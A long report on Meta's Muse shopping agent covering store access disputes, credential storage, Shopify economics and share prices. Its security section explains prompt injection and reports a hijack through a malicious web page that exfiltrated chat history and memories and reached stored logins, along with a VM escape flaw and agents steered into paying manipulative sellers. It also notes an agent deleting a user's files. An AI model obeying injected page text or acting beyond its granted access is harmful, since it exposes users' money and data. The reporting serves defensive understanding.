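| User-agent string | The name the program gives itself | Anyone can send a false name |
| Network address | Which company's computers the visit comes from | Addresses change, and unrelated programs may share them |
| Signed requests | Which company runs the agent | The signature doesn't identify the customer |
| Account permission | Which customer authorized the agent, and for what | The store has to build and offer the connection |
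| Payment token or one-time card | That someone authorized a payment | It comes only at checkout, after the agent has browsed the store |

Signed requests are the best defense against impostors. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the store checks the signature against the matching public key. Web Bot Auth is one such scheme. A scraper could call itself Muse in its user-agent string, but it couldn't produce Meta's signature without the secret key.

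A store can also identify the customer by offering account permission. The customer logs in on the store's own website and authorizes the agent to, say, place orders but not change the delivery address. The store then gives the agent a token to present on each visit, and the customer can cancel the token later. Many apps already connect to people's online calendars this way. If the agent also signed its requests, the store could identify both the agent and the customer who authorized it.

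Every browser sends a user-agent string, but more reliable ways to identify agents are still being adopted. In July 2026 Fastly, a company that delivers web pages for other businesses, joined a group that works on identifying agents and is led by the credit bureau Experian. Two standards organizations, W3C and GS1, held a workshop on shopping by people and AI agents on September 8 and 9, just as Muse launched. PPC Land noted that the industry was still trying to agree on what an agent may do on a merchant's behalf.

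Amazon and Meta already have a place to discuss this, since Amazon joined the technical council of UCP on the same day as Meta.

An agent that identifies itself is easier to block. The Ninth Circuit noted that an accurate user-agent string would have let Amazon keep the Assistant out. Amazon had presented identification as a way to improve customers' experience, but Perplexity had good reason to expect a block, because Amazon had told it before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not allowed in the store.

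### The case for the shopper and the case for the store

The best argument for the shopper is that customers may already log in, look up which ink they bought last time and order it again, so it shouldn't matter whether they click the buttons themselves or use software to do it. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* says there was no gate to get around because the account holder had opened it. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, also argues that users operate the Assistant and Perplexity does not.

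This argument is stronger because people also use other tools to shop, such as password managers that fill in forms and screen readers that help blind shoppers navigate a page. If a store could make using a piece of software count as hacking by forbidding it in its terms, it could do the same to these tools.

The store's best argument is that customers can share only what belongs to them. A gym member can't let a friend in by lending them a membership card, even if they trust the friend. Amazon owns its computers, and it has to handle the returns when an agent makes a mistake. "Buy with Pro" shows that the worry about returns is plausible. An agent with millions of users also differs from a friend because a single flaw in its software can cause the same wrong order thousands of times.

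The shopper has the better argument about hacking law, since a person using their own account and password is far from what most people mean by a hacker. On disclosure, the store's argument is stronger, because telling it that an agent is placing the order is a small burden on the shopper and could help the store trace mistakes. Neither argument settles whether a store should be free to refuse an agent that identifies itself and behaves well.

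### The competition argument

For most stores, the freedom to refuse agents seems harmless. If a small stationery shop refuses them, its customers can easily buy ink elsewhere. But many people do most of their online shopping at Amazon. By refusing outside agents, Amazon can make its own assistant the only one that works in its store, even if a competitor's is better.

Perplexity made a version of this argument to the Ninth Circuit, saying Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). When the dispute became public, Perplexity had similarly accused Amazon of caring more about "ads, sponsored results" and upselling than about shoppers (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

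The Ninth Circuit was sympathetic to part of this, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". But the judges were considering whether an injunction served the public interest, and they did not find that Amazon had broken competition law. US antitrust law generally lets even a powerful company choose whom it does business with, and the exceptions are narrow. Perplexity would have to prove much more to force Amazon to open its store.

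The argument is also less persuasive coming from Meta. Muse has found millions of users and large retail partners without Amazon, so the block hasn't kept it out of the market. Meta has the money and the popular apps to negotiate with Amazon as an equal. A start-up has neither, so a store that admits agents only through private deals may end up with only the largest agents.

### What would settle the question

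A ruling on Amazon's contract claims would help most in the near term, because it could establish whether a store can enforce its terms against the company behind an agent, wherever the agent runs. Another ruling about Comet under the CFAA would not settle the status of cloud agents. Settling that would take a case about an agent like Muse, but Amazon and Meta are negotiating rather than litigating.

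Congress could resolve the hacking question by amending the CFAA so that either the account holder's permission authorizes an agent or the store's refusal overrides that permission. Either rule would be clearer than a test based on which computer sent the request. Developers could pass that test by moving the browser from the cloud to the shopper's phone, without changing what the agent does.

A technical standard could solve the identification problem but couldn't oblige a store to admit anyone. A law could do both by requiring agents to prove who runs them and which customer they act for, and requiring dominant stores to admit agents that meet published safety rules. Smaller stores could still refuse. European payments law already does something similar for banks. They must let licensed payment apps use a customer's account if the customer agrees, and the apps must identify themselves to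 the bank.

Such a law would still have to specify whether Amazon could charge agents for access and whether they could leave out sponsored products. If Amazon could set any fee, it could keep agents out by charging too much.

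## Whether Muse is safe with logins and money

Amazon complains that Muse captures its customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse can't see them. Both claims can be true, because Meta's computers can hold a password that the AI model never reads.

Researchers have since broken through some of Meta's protections, and one group reached Muse's stored logins in a laboratory test. A shopper's money is probably safer than their passwords, at least when they pay with Link's one-time card.

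### Where a password goes

Meta says that when a shopper types a store password into Muse's browser, the password goes into secure storage, as do the shopper's payment details.

Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that the real credential for a connected service, such as email, sits in a store that the agent can't open. Sentinel, the program that checks Muse's outgoing traffic, inserts the credential when a request to the service leaves the machine.

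Hiding the shopper's password from Muse helps, because Muse can't reveal it to a fake store that asks for it. But hiding the password doesn't limit what Muse can do once it has logged in. It can read the shopper's address and past orders, and it can put the wrong lamp in the cart.

The design also doesn't address Amazon's main worry. Amazon customers' passwords end up in another company's data center, where Amazon can't check how well that company protects them. If someone stole them, Amazon would have to deal with the hijacked accounts.

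"Captured" is still a loaded word for passwords that shoppers enter themselves. It fits better if a shopper didn't realize that Meta's system would keep the password.

### How Meta contains the agent

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta's engineers assumed Muse would make mistakes and that attackers would try to control it through what it reads, so they tried to limit the damage. Each person's Muse has its own virtual machine, so an attacker who takes over one agent shouldn't be able to reach anyone else's.

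On each machine, Muse works inside a sealed area with the user's files and the tools it runs. Sentinel and the credential store are outside that area. Even a program with full administrator rights inside the sealed area doesn't have those rights over the rest of the machine.

When Muse orders the lamp, several controls apply:

1. Separate safety models inspect what goes into and comes out of the main AI model, partly to catch web pages that try to give Muse orders.
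2. Sentinel holds the order until the shopper approves it.
3. The activity log records the purchase. Users open the log by tapping the agent's avatar, which also shows the permissions they have granted, according to PPC Land.

The log can help a shopper trace an unexpected purchase, but only after the order has gone through. It is also a personal record, and Columbus found no equivalent for employers, so a company may not know that an employee has given Muse a work login.

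### What Meta itself could see

Meta's policies forbid it from looking inside users' virtual machines, but it technically could. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that David Singleton, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, acknowledged this to Wired. Users therefore have to trust Meta and its employees to follow the policies.

Muse Confidential VM, the encrypted version that Meta promised for late 2026, is meant to remove the need for that trust. It would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that hides data even from the computer's owner. Meta does not appear to have released it by early December.

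The new version would also have to protect data that leaves the virtual machine. At launch, Muse sent what Sheasha calls "limited data" elsewhere for Meta's AI models to process. Encrypting the virtual machine wouldn't hide a conversation once it reached a model on another computer, unless Meta protected that computer the same way.

Even perfect encryption would not protect a user's data from someone who gained control of Muse, because Muse has to read that data to be useful.

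### How a web page can mislead an agent

An AI model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it can mistake the page's text for the user's request. For example, a model might obey a sentence on a lamp's page telling AI agents that this is the only acceptable lamp, even though a person would dismiss it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Meta trained the model behind Muse to recognize such text, but didn't rely on training alone. It offers researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user, which suggests it expects some attempts to work.

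Meta published a rule of thumb for this problem in 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of these abilities:

- It reads content from sources that nobody has vetted.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or send information out.

Muse needs all three to buy a lamp from an unfamiliar store, so it needs supervision under Meta's own rule. The approval step provides that supervision for purchases.

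A structured checkout leaves less room for misleading text than browser mode does. In the browser, Muse may have to read reviews, ads and pop-ups, many of which the store didn't write, before deciding where to click. A structured checkout sends the price, quantity and shipping options in labeled fields and leaves out reviews. Ordinary software can confirm that the lamp costs $70 and that the shopper approved that amount.

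Some risk remains, because merchants still write the product descriptions and Muse may have read a misleading page before it reached the checkout. Another advantage of the structured route is that Muse may not need a password for the store if the shopper pays with a token from a wallet such as Shop Pay.

### What security researchers have found

The most serious public finding concerns the stored logins. On November 20, the security company NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could take over Muse (Cornelißen, *Meta Muse*, 2026). In the test, the researchers sent the user's chat history and Muse's saved memories to an outside server, and could also alter them. They then reached the store where Muse keeps the logins for connected accounts.

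NebuSec said that the attack had affected no real users and that Meta had fixed all the flaws before NebuSec published its research. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) also reported the fixes. Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes two days after the disclosure.

The test weakens Meta's case. Meta had built the system to contain a hijacked agent, but a hijacked agent led researchers to credentials that the agent was never supposed to see. The data also left without an approval request, so even a careful user would have had no chance to refuse.

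In Meta's favor, NebuSec had to combine three separate flaws. A simpler design that gave the agent its passwords directly would have needed fewer.

On September 21, Patrick Wardle, who runs a nonprofit for Mac security, disclosed a flaw in Muse's four-day-old Mac app. The flaw let malicious software already running on a Mac take control of the user's Muse, and Wardle used a compromised session to locate a linked iPhone. Columbus reports that Meta fixed the app within a day. Singleton stressed that an attacker couldn't exploit the flaw remotely, but Wardle warned that attackers could trick people into running the malicious software.

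Later that week, The Information reported a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher found the flaw through Meta's reward program, and Meta initially gave it the company's third-highest severity rating, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). Reuters also reported that Meta was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. The warning may make people more careful about what they connect, but it can't protect logins they have already saved.

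Ofonagoro (2026), in *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links*, reports that in October researchers found more than 6,800 links to shared Muse chats in records of internet address lookups. Users had created the links, presumably for people they knew, but strangers could find them without breaking into a virtual machine. Some of the conversations were sensitive, and Meta suspended sharing.

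Before launch, Meta's engineers found at least one flaw that could have let an ordinary Muse user break out of their virtual machine and reach Meta's internal databases, according to Koebler (2026) in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*. Such an escape could also expose other users' machines, which is why Meta pays its highest reward, $300,000, for finding one.

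Meta fixed these flaws before Muse opened to the public. But according to an internal post that Koebler saw, the wider effort to strengthen the system began on August 27 and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched on September 8, so some of this work probably continued after people started connecting their accounts.

An anonymous source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. The internal post supports the claim that the work was rushed, though Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch isn't necessarily unusual. The prediction of a breach is one person's report of colleagues' opinions.

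Reward programs are meant to turn up flaws, and Meta appears to have repaired the serious ones quickly. Still, within three months of launch, researchers had found problems in the Mac app, the sharing feature and the virtual machine. A cautious shopper could let Muse search for lamps and pay with a one-time card, but keep it out of accounts that hold a saved card or years of order history.

### How well agents choose products

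An agent can make a damaging mistake without any attacker. Axios recalled that an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, who works at Meta, after she gave it access to her email. In shopping, the more likely mistake is a poor choice, and researchers have tested for this in simulated stores.

Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store and asked AI agents to buy one of eight similar products on a page. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to measure how much each feature affected the choice. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

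The agents generally favored lower prices and better ratings, but a product's position on the page also strongly affected their choices. All the models favored the top row, though the column they favored varied by model. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to favor those the store endorsed. Sellers could gain a substantial share of sales by having another AI system make small changes to their product descriptions.

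The agent could therefore choose a lamp because of its position or wording, and the shopper who approved it would have no way to tell. People have such biases too, but if millions of shoppers use the same agent, the same biases affect all their purchases, and sellers have a strong reason to learn what those biases are.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a more complicated market, in which 100 agents acting for customers dealt with 300 acting for businesses. The agents searched, exchanged messages, compared offers and paid. The researchers then calculated how much each customer gained from the purchase after subtracting the price.

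The best models came close to the ideal result when the search showed them suitable businesses, but all the models tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Agents also tended to make worse choices when they had more businesses to consider.

The same researchers had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents, for example with false credentials or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attempts, but some got GPT-4o to send every payment to the manipulative businesses. So an agent's safety with money can depend as much on the model behind it as on the checkout it uses.

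Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones are much more capable. Neither experiment included Muse Spark, which Meta first released in April 2026. Profound says it extracted instructions from Muse that limit the assistant to three stores on the open web, which is some reason to test it for the same bias toward early options.

Shopify's test of its WebMCP tools is more recent, but it measured whether an agent could finish an order, not whether it chose the right product. Repeating the mock store experiment with Muse would show how often Muse picks a product when a better or cheaper one is available.

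### What shoppers say about trust

Three days after Muse launched, Fortune reported that most people didn't want AI to spend their money. Its main evidence was a survey by Vogue Business, a fashion trade publication. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, gives these results:

| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Would let an AI agent shop for them, even if it knew their taste and purchase history | 31% |
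| Trusted AI chatbots' recommendations and summaries | 24% |
| Would not share card details | 72% |
| Would not share browsing history | 46% |
| Would not share their location | 40% |

The survey's figures are weak evidence about shopping in general. It asked about fashion and beauty, which many people enjoy shopping for, and someone who would never let an agent choose a dress might happily let it reorder printer paper. According to Sataua, most respondents had never tried AI for this kind of shopping, so many were imagining what it would be like.

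The answer about card details is also hard to apply to Muse, because some of the 72% might accept Link's one-time card, while others might still object to an agent spending their money.

Muse had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, Columbus reports, citing the app research company Sensor Tower. People who chose to install an AI agent probably trust it more than the average shopper does, but Mark Zuckerberg's October figures suggest that most users hadn't shopped with it.

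Meta has a trust problem of its own, which a survey about AI in general can't measure. A shopper might trust an agent to choose a lamp but not want Meta to run it. Sataua points to the company's long record of privacy disputes, including a $5 billion penalty from the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

### Who pays for a mistake

No well-documented case of a Muse purchase going wrong, with a known loss, appears to have become public by early December. With millions of users, there have almost certainly been some wrong sizes and unwanted orders, but most would end in an ordinary return. Who bears the loss depends mainly on what the shopper approved:

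| What happened | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| Muse chose the wrong lamp and the shopper approved it | The shopper, unless the store accepts a return or Link's protections apply |
| The shopper approved the right lamp and the store sent another | The store |
| An attacker used Muse to buy a lamp without the shopper's approval | The card issuer or the store |

The shopper's position is weakest in the first case. Nearly every US state has adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a binding contract for the person who uses it. A store that shipped exactly what Muse ordered can argue that it fulfilled the contract. The shopper's tap on Allow strengthens this argument, even if the shopper looked only at the price.

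Under US law, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorized payments, and many card issuers waive even that. Debit card users can lose more if they wait too long to report the problem. A store that has to refund a fraudulent order may lose both the goods and the money, so stores have a practical reason to worry about agents they can't identify.

The harder case is a purchase the shopper authorized only in general terms. Suppose Meta later let people approve a monthly budget for household goods, and a misleading page led Muse to spend it on ten lamps. The shopper could say they never agreed to buy the lamps, and the bank could answer that they had given the agent permission to spend. Approving each purchase largely avoids this dispute, which is a good reason to keep the step even when it becomes tedious.

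Meta made Muse and is best placed to correct the agent's mistakes, but its launch post doesn't promise to repay shoppers for them. The purchase protections it advertised come through Link and an insurer. If Meta itself covered Muse's proven mistakes, it would have a direct financial reason to reduce them, and shoppers would have less need to work out who was at fault for a mistaken purchase.

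## Whether AI checkout brings sales, and who profits

Shopify reported in November 2026 that orders from AI searches had more than tripled in a year, but didn't disclose the number. Neither Shopify nor Meta appears to have published a total for Muse's purchases at Shopify stores.

More is known about what a store pays on an AI checkout order. Whether the store gains from the order depends largely on whether the shopper would have bought from it anyway.

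### Shopify's AI orders

Merchants sold $119.1 billion of goods through Shopify in the third quarter, up from $92.0 billion a year earlier. Orders from AI searches rose 3.3 times over the same period, from a base Shopify called small, Rijo reported.

Shopify has published similar figures before. In late 2025, Harley Finkelstein told analysts that "orders attributed to AI searches" had reached 11 times their January level, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify President*. By September 2026, the company was saying that AI orders had tripled in a year, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites*. AI orders are growing fast, but each figure compares them only with earlier AI orders.

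"Attributed to AI searches" is also a loose description. If someone asks ChatGPT for a backpack, follows a link to a store and pays there, the order probably counts. But if they remember the store's name and type it into a browser the next day, Shopify may record an ordinary visit, so the count could miss some sales that began with an AI assistant. It could also include orders from shoppers who would have found the same backpack through Google.

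The figure covers AI searches in general, and Muse was available for only 23 of the quarter's 92 days, so it is weak evidence about Muse.

### What 3.3 times could mean

Shopify's total sales rose 29%. If the number of orders rose by about as much, AI's share of them grew by a factor of 3.3 ÷ 1.29, or about 2.6. The result depends on the starting share, which Shopify hasn't published. The shares in the first column below are hypothetical, and the dollar figures assume that an AI order is worth as much as any other order:

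| Hypothetical AI share, third quarter of 2025 | Share a year later | Value of AI orders a year later | Portion of Shopify's sales growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.026% | $30 million | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | $304 million | 0.8% |
| 1% | 2.6% | $3.0 billion | 7.8% |

Shopify's statement fits all three rows, although the last has 100 times as many AI orders as the first.

AI orders probably account for less than half of the growth in merchants' sales. To account for half, they would have had to make up about 6% of sales a year earlier and 16% now, and Shopify is unlikely to have called 6% of its sales a small base. PYMNTS's *Shopify Revenue Jumps 32% as Agent-Driven Commerce Surges* (2026) therefore went further than the figure allows when it linked the company's growth to shoppers' use of AI agents.

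Growth in merchants' total sales has also been steady, at 30% in each of the first three quarters of 2026 after adjusting for exchange rates, according to Shopify's investor presentation. If AI had been adding many new orders, growth would probably have sped up, unless other sales were slowing. More likely, AI orders were still few, or many of them replaced orders the stores would have received anyway.

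### Whether AI orders are new sales

Finkelstein said on November 3 that agents were bringing new traffic to Shopify and helping shoppers discover brands, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Shares Fall as GMV and Subscription Gross Profit Miss Forecasts* (2026). Shopify has also argued that AI traffic adds to traffic from other sources, because visits from traditional search were up 1.3 times over two years while AI traffic multiplied.

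Visits to stores from search have still grown, but they may have grown more slowly than they would have without AI. Shopify's revenue rose about 72% over two years, based on the growth rate in FinancialContent's *Shopify’s (NASDAQ:SHOP) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026). Visits from search rose much less. Some shoppers may have moved from search engines to assistants, or stores may have become better at selling to the visitors they had.

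Shopify could test whether AI checkout increases sales by delaying the Meta channel for a random group of new stores and comparing their total sales with those of stores that had it from the start. Comparing stores that kept the channel with stores that switched it off would be less reliable, because merchants who manage their settings closely may differ in other ways.

### How much Muse might be selling

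The best figures on Muse are still those Mark Zuckerberg gave on October 21, when it had more than 10 million users. Based on those figures, purchases would total about $500 million if each user who shopped with Muse bought once.

Shopify's merchants sell about $56 billion of goods in six weeks, which is how long Muse had then been available. Even if all purchases through Muse had been at Shopify stores, they would have made up less than 1% of those sales. The share could be much lower, since people also use Muse to shop elsewhere and some who "shopped" may only have compared products. It could also be higher than this estimate if many users bought several things.

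EconoTimes described buying through Shop Pay in Muse as something users could already do, which is some evidence that the feature had launched by November. But the article included no purchase figures and may only have been describing the partnership.

The number of stores prepared for agents is also a poor guide to sales. The May scan that found UCP files on almost no websites predates Muse's launch, and there appears to be no comparable newer count. A store can also have the file without receiving any orders from agents, or sell to an agent in browser mode without the file.

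### Why OpenAI moved away from checkout

ChatGPT's Instant Checkout is the clearest sign that people may use an AI assistant to choose products without wanting to pay there. OpenAI introduced the feature in September 2025, with Shopify as a launch partner. Six months later, after reports of disappointing early trials, OpenAI announced shopping improvements that didn't include checkout, Retail TouchPoints reported.

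The improvements let shoppers browse pictures, compare items side by side and upload a photo to find something similar. OpenAI acknowledged that people mainly used ChatGPT for this kind of product discovery. A spokesperson said that purchases would, for now, continue on merchants' own websites and apps.

Retailers' fear of losing control of the sale may have contributed. Joe Doran of Botify, which helps retailers appear in AI search, said the change showed that OpenAI was "listening to retailers", but he had a reason to emphasize his customers' side. More retailers would probably have accepted losing control if shoppers had bought eagerly.

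OpenAI retreated mainly from the checkout it ran itself, and some other ways of buying inside ChatGPT remained. Walmart launched its own app there on the day of the announcement, with an assistant called Sparky that supports the whole purchase. Shopify's merchants also kept their own checkout there.

Muse might do better because people install it to get tasks done, while many ChatGPT users only want information. Muse users can also save a payment method once and approve later purchases with a tap. But with Meta's direct checkout, as with Instant Checkout, the shopper pays without seeing the store. If ChatGPT users wanted to look at a store before paying, Muse users may too. OpenAI has since launched Dots, its rival to Muse, so it evidently still sees a future for agents.

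### Who gets what from a $100 order

Suppose Muse buys a backpack for $100 in total from a small US store through direct checkout. The store pays a processing fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which has long been Shopify's standard charge for online card payments on its Basic plan. Stores on more expensive plans pay less.

| Who | Amount | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant | $96.80, before the cost of the backpack, shipping and taxes | Whether Meta will charge merchants later |
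| Shopify, the banks and other payment companies | $3.20 in processing fees | How they divide it, and whether Shopify passes any of it to Meta |
| Meta | No announced commission | Any payment between Meta and Shopify |

Ehsan was more cautious about the fees, noting that Shopify's management was referring to the company's own services for agents when it promised "no new fees." However, Shopify's documentation for the Meta channel lists no additional selling fee for merchants.

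Shopify doesn't keep the whole $3.20, because the shopper's bank and the card network take a large part of it. According to its accounts, Shopify's gross profit for the quarter, its revenue minus the direct costs of providing its services, was $1.781 billion. Subscriptions accounted for $661 million of that, and payments and other merchant services for the remaining $1.12 billion. As a rough estimate, Shopify therefore keeps about 94 cents of every $100 in sales, based on total sales of $119.1 billion.

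This average covers Shopify's whole business, including services such as loans to merchants. It also includes sales that Shopify's payment service doesn't process. That service handled 65% of merchants' sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS. Still, the average suggests that Shopify makes roughly a dollar on the backpack before paying for staff, research and marketing.

Shopify would struggle to fund a commission for Meta. A 2% commission would be $2 on a $100 order, which is more than Shopify's average gross profit on that order. The merchant would probably end up paying, either through a new Shopify fee or directly to Meta.

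Shop Pay doesn't seem to earn Shopify a higher fee than other card payments, since Ehsan reports that merchants pay their existing rates for it. If Muse entered a one-time card from Stripe's Link wallet at the same store, Shopify would presumably process that card for a similar fee. Shopify benefits from Shop Pay in Muse because the purchase is more likely to go through and the shopper keeps using Shopify's wallet instead of Stripe's.

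### When a store comes out ahead

A merchant gains from an order it would not otherwise have received. If the backpack costs the store $60 to buy, pack and ship, the store keeps $36.80 before taxes and overheads. If the shopper would otherwise have bought the same backpack on the store's website, the store pays about the same processing fee and earns nothing extra.

The store may even lose a little on orders that move from its website to Muse, because it can't track the shopper in the usual way or suggest a rain cover. If each of those orders costs the store $5 in later profit, it would need 12 of every 100 Muse orders to be new ones to break even. The 12 new orders would bring in about $442, and the 88 that moved would cost it $440.

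A store with thin margins needs many more new orders. If the backpack cost $90 to supply, a new order would leave only $6.80, and the store would need 43 of every 100 orders to be new. Small stores selling distinctive goods are therefore more likely to profit than stores reselling widely available products, especially if agents compare prices.

A store can gain from a Muse sale it would have made anyway if it saves on advertising. It might have spent $15 on Facebook or Google ads to win that shopper, and it would save that money if Muse found the backpack in Shopify's Catalog at no charge to the store.

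If the ad had been on Facebook, Meta would lose $15 in advertising revenue and earn $2 from a 2% commission. Meta could still profit from Muse if most of the assistant's purchases replaced ads on Google or sales at Amazon, or if enough users bought subscriptions. If Muse's early purchases totaled $500 million, as estimated, that commission would bring in $10 million, a tiny fraction of Meta's advertising revenue.

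Shoppers could pay less if agents compare more stores than people do, or negotiate. Finkelstein told CNBC that Shopify wasn't seeing prices fall, according to EconoTimes. But agents probably place so few orders that an effect would be hard to see in Shopify's overall prices. It would appear first in products that many stores sell, such as a well-known brand of backpack, because an agent can easily find the cheapest seller.

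### Shopify's share price

Investors were betting on future profits from the Muse deal, with no sales figures for Muse to go by. In mid-September, Shopify's shares traded near $130, down about 19% since the start of the year. Holloway reported that the shares rose 8% after the announcement, extending a two-day rally.

Shopify was worth about $158 billion in mid-September, so an 8% rise is worth more than $12 billion. It earns 94 cents of gross profit per $100 of sales, so it would need over $100 billion of additional sales a year to earn another $1 billion. Investors may have expected agents to bring in sales on that scale eventually. They may also have been relieved that Meta chose to work with Shopify, since an agent that sent shoppers elsewhere could have hurt Shopify's existing sales.

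By November 2 the shares had climbed to about $156. Shopify published its results the next morning, and before trading opened the price dropped 15.1% to $132.50, according to FinancialContent. Many headlines used that figure, but the fall had shrunk by the end of the day:

- In the first minutes of regular trading, the shares were down as much as 13%, at just under $136, as the German article *Shopify-Aktie -13%* (2026) reported.
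- At the close in Toronto, they were down 16.77 Canadian dollars at 200.95. Baystreet.ca's *TSX Negative as Election Worries Continue* gave this as a 6.6% fall, but its own dollar figures work out to 7.7%.

The broader market doesn't explain the drop. The Nasdaq rose about 0.8% that day and Toronto's main index fell by less than 1%, based on the closing figures in BNN Bloomberg's *S&P/TSX composite down more than 250 points, U.S. stock markets mixed* (2026).

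The press mostly blamed results that fell slightly short of forecasts. Merchants' sales were $119.15 billion, less than 1% below the $120.03 billion analysts had expected. Revenue was about $10 million below one forecast. Subscription revenue and the profit on it also fell short, though adjusted earnings per share were higher than expected.

Shopify's spending plans may have added to the disappointment. Its operating costs had fallen to 32% of revenue from 37% a year earlier, but Rijo reported that the company planned to spend more in the holiday quarter and expected its profit margins to stop improving for now. Shopify still forecast revenue growth in the low-30% range, close to the 32.1% analysts expected.

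None of these explanations concerned orders from AI agents. The company's shares had risen about 20% in seven weeks, so its results could easily disappoint investors even with sales growing 29%. The drop and the September rise are therefore both poor evidence of whether Muse succeeds at selling.
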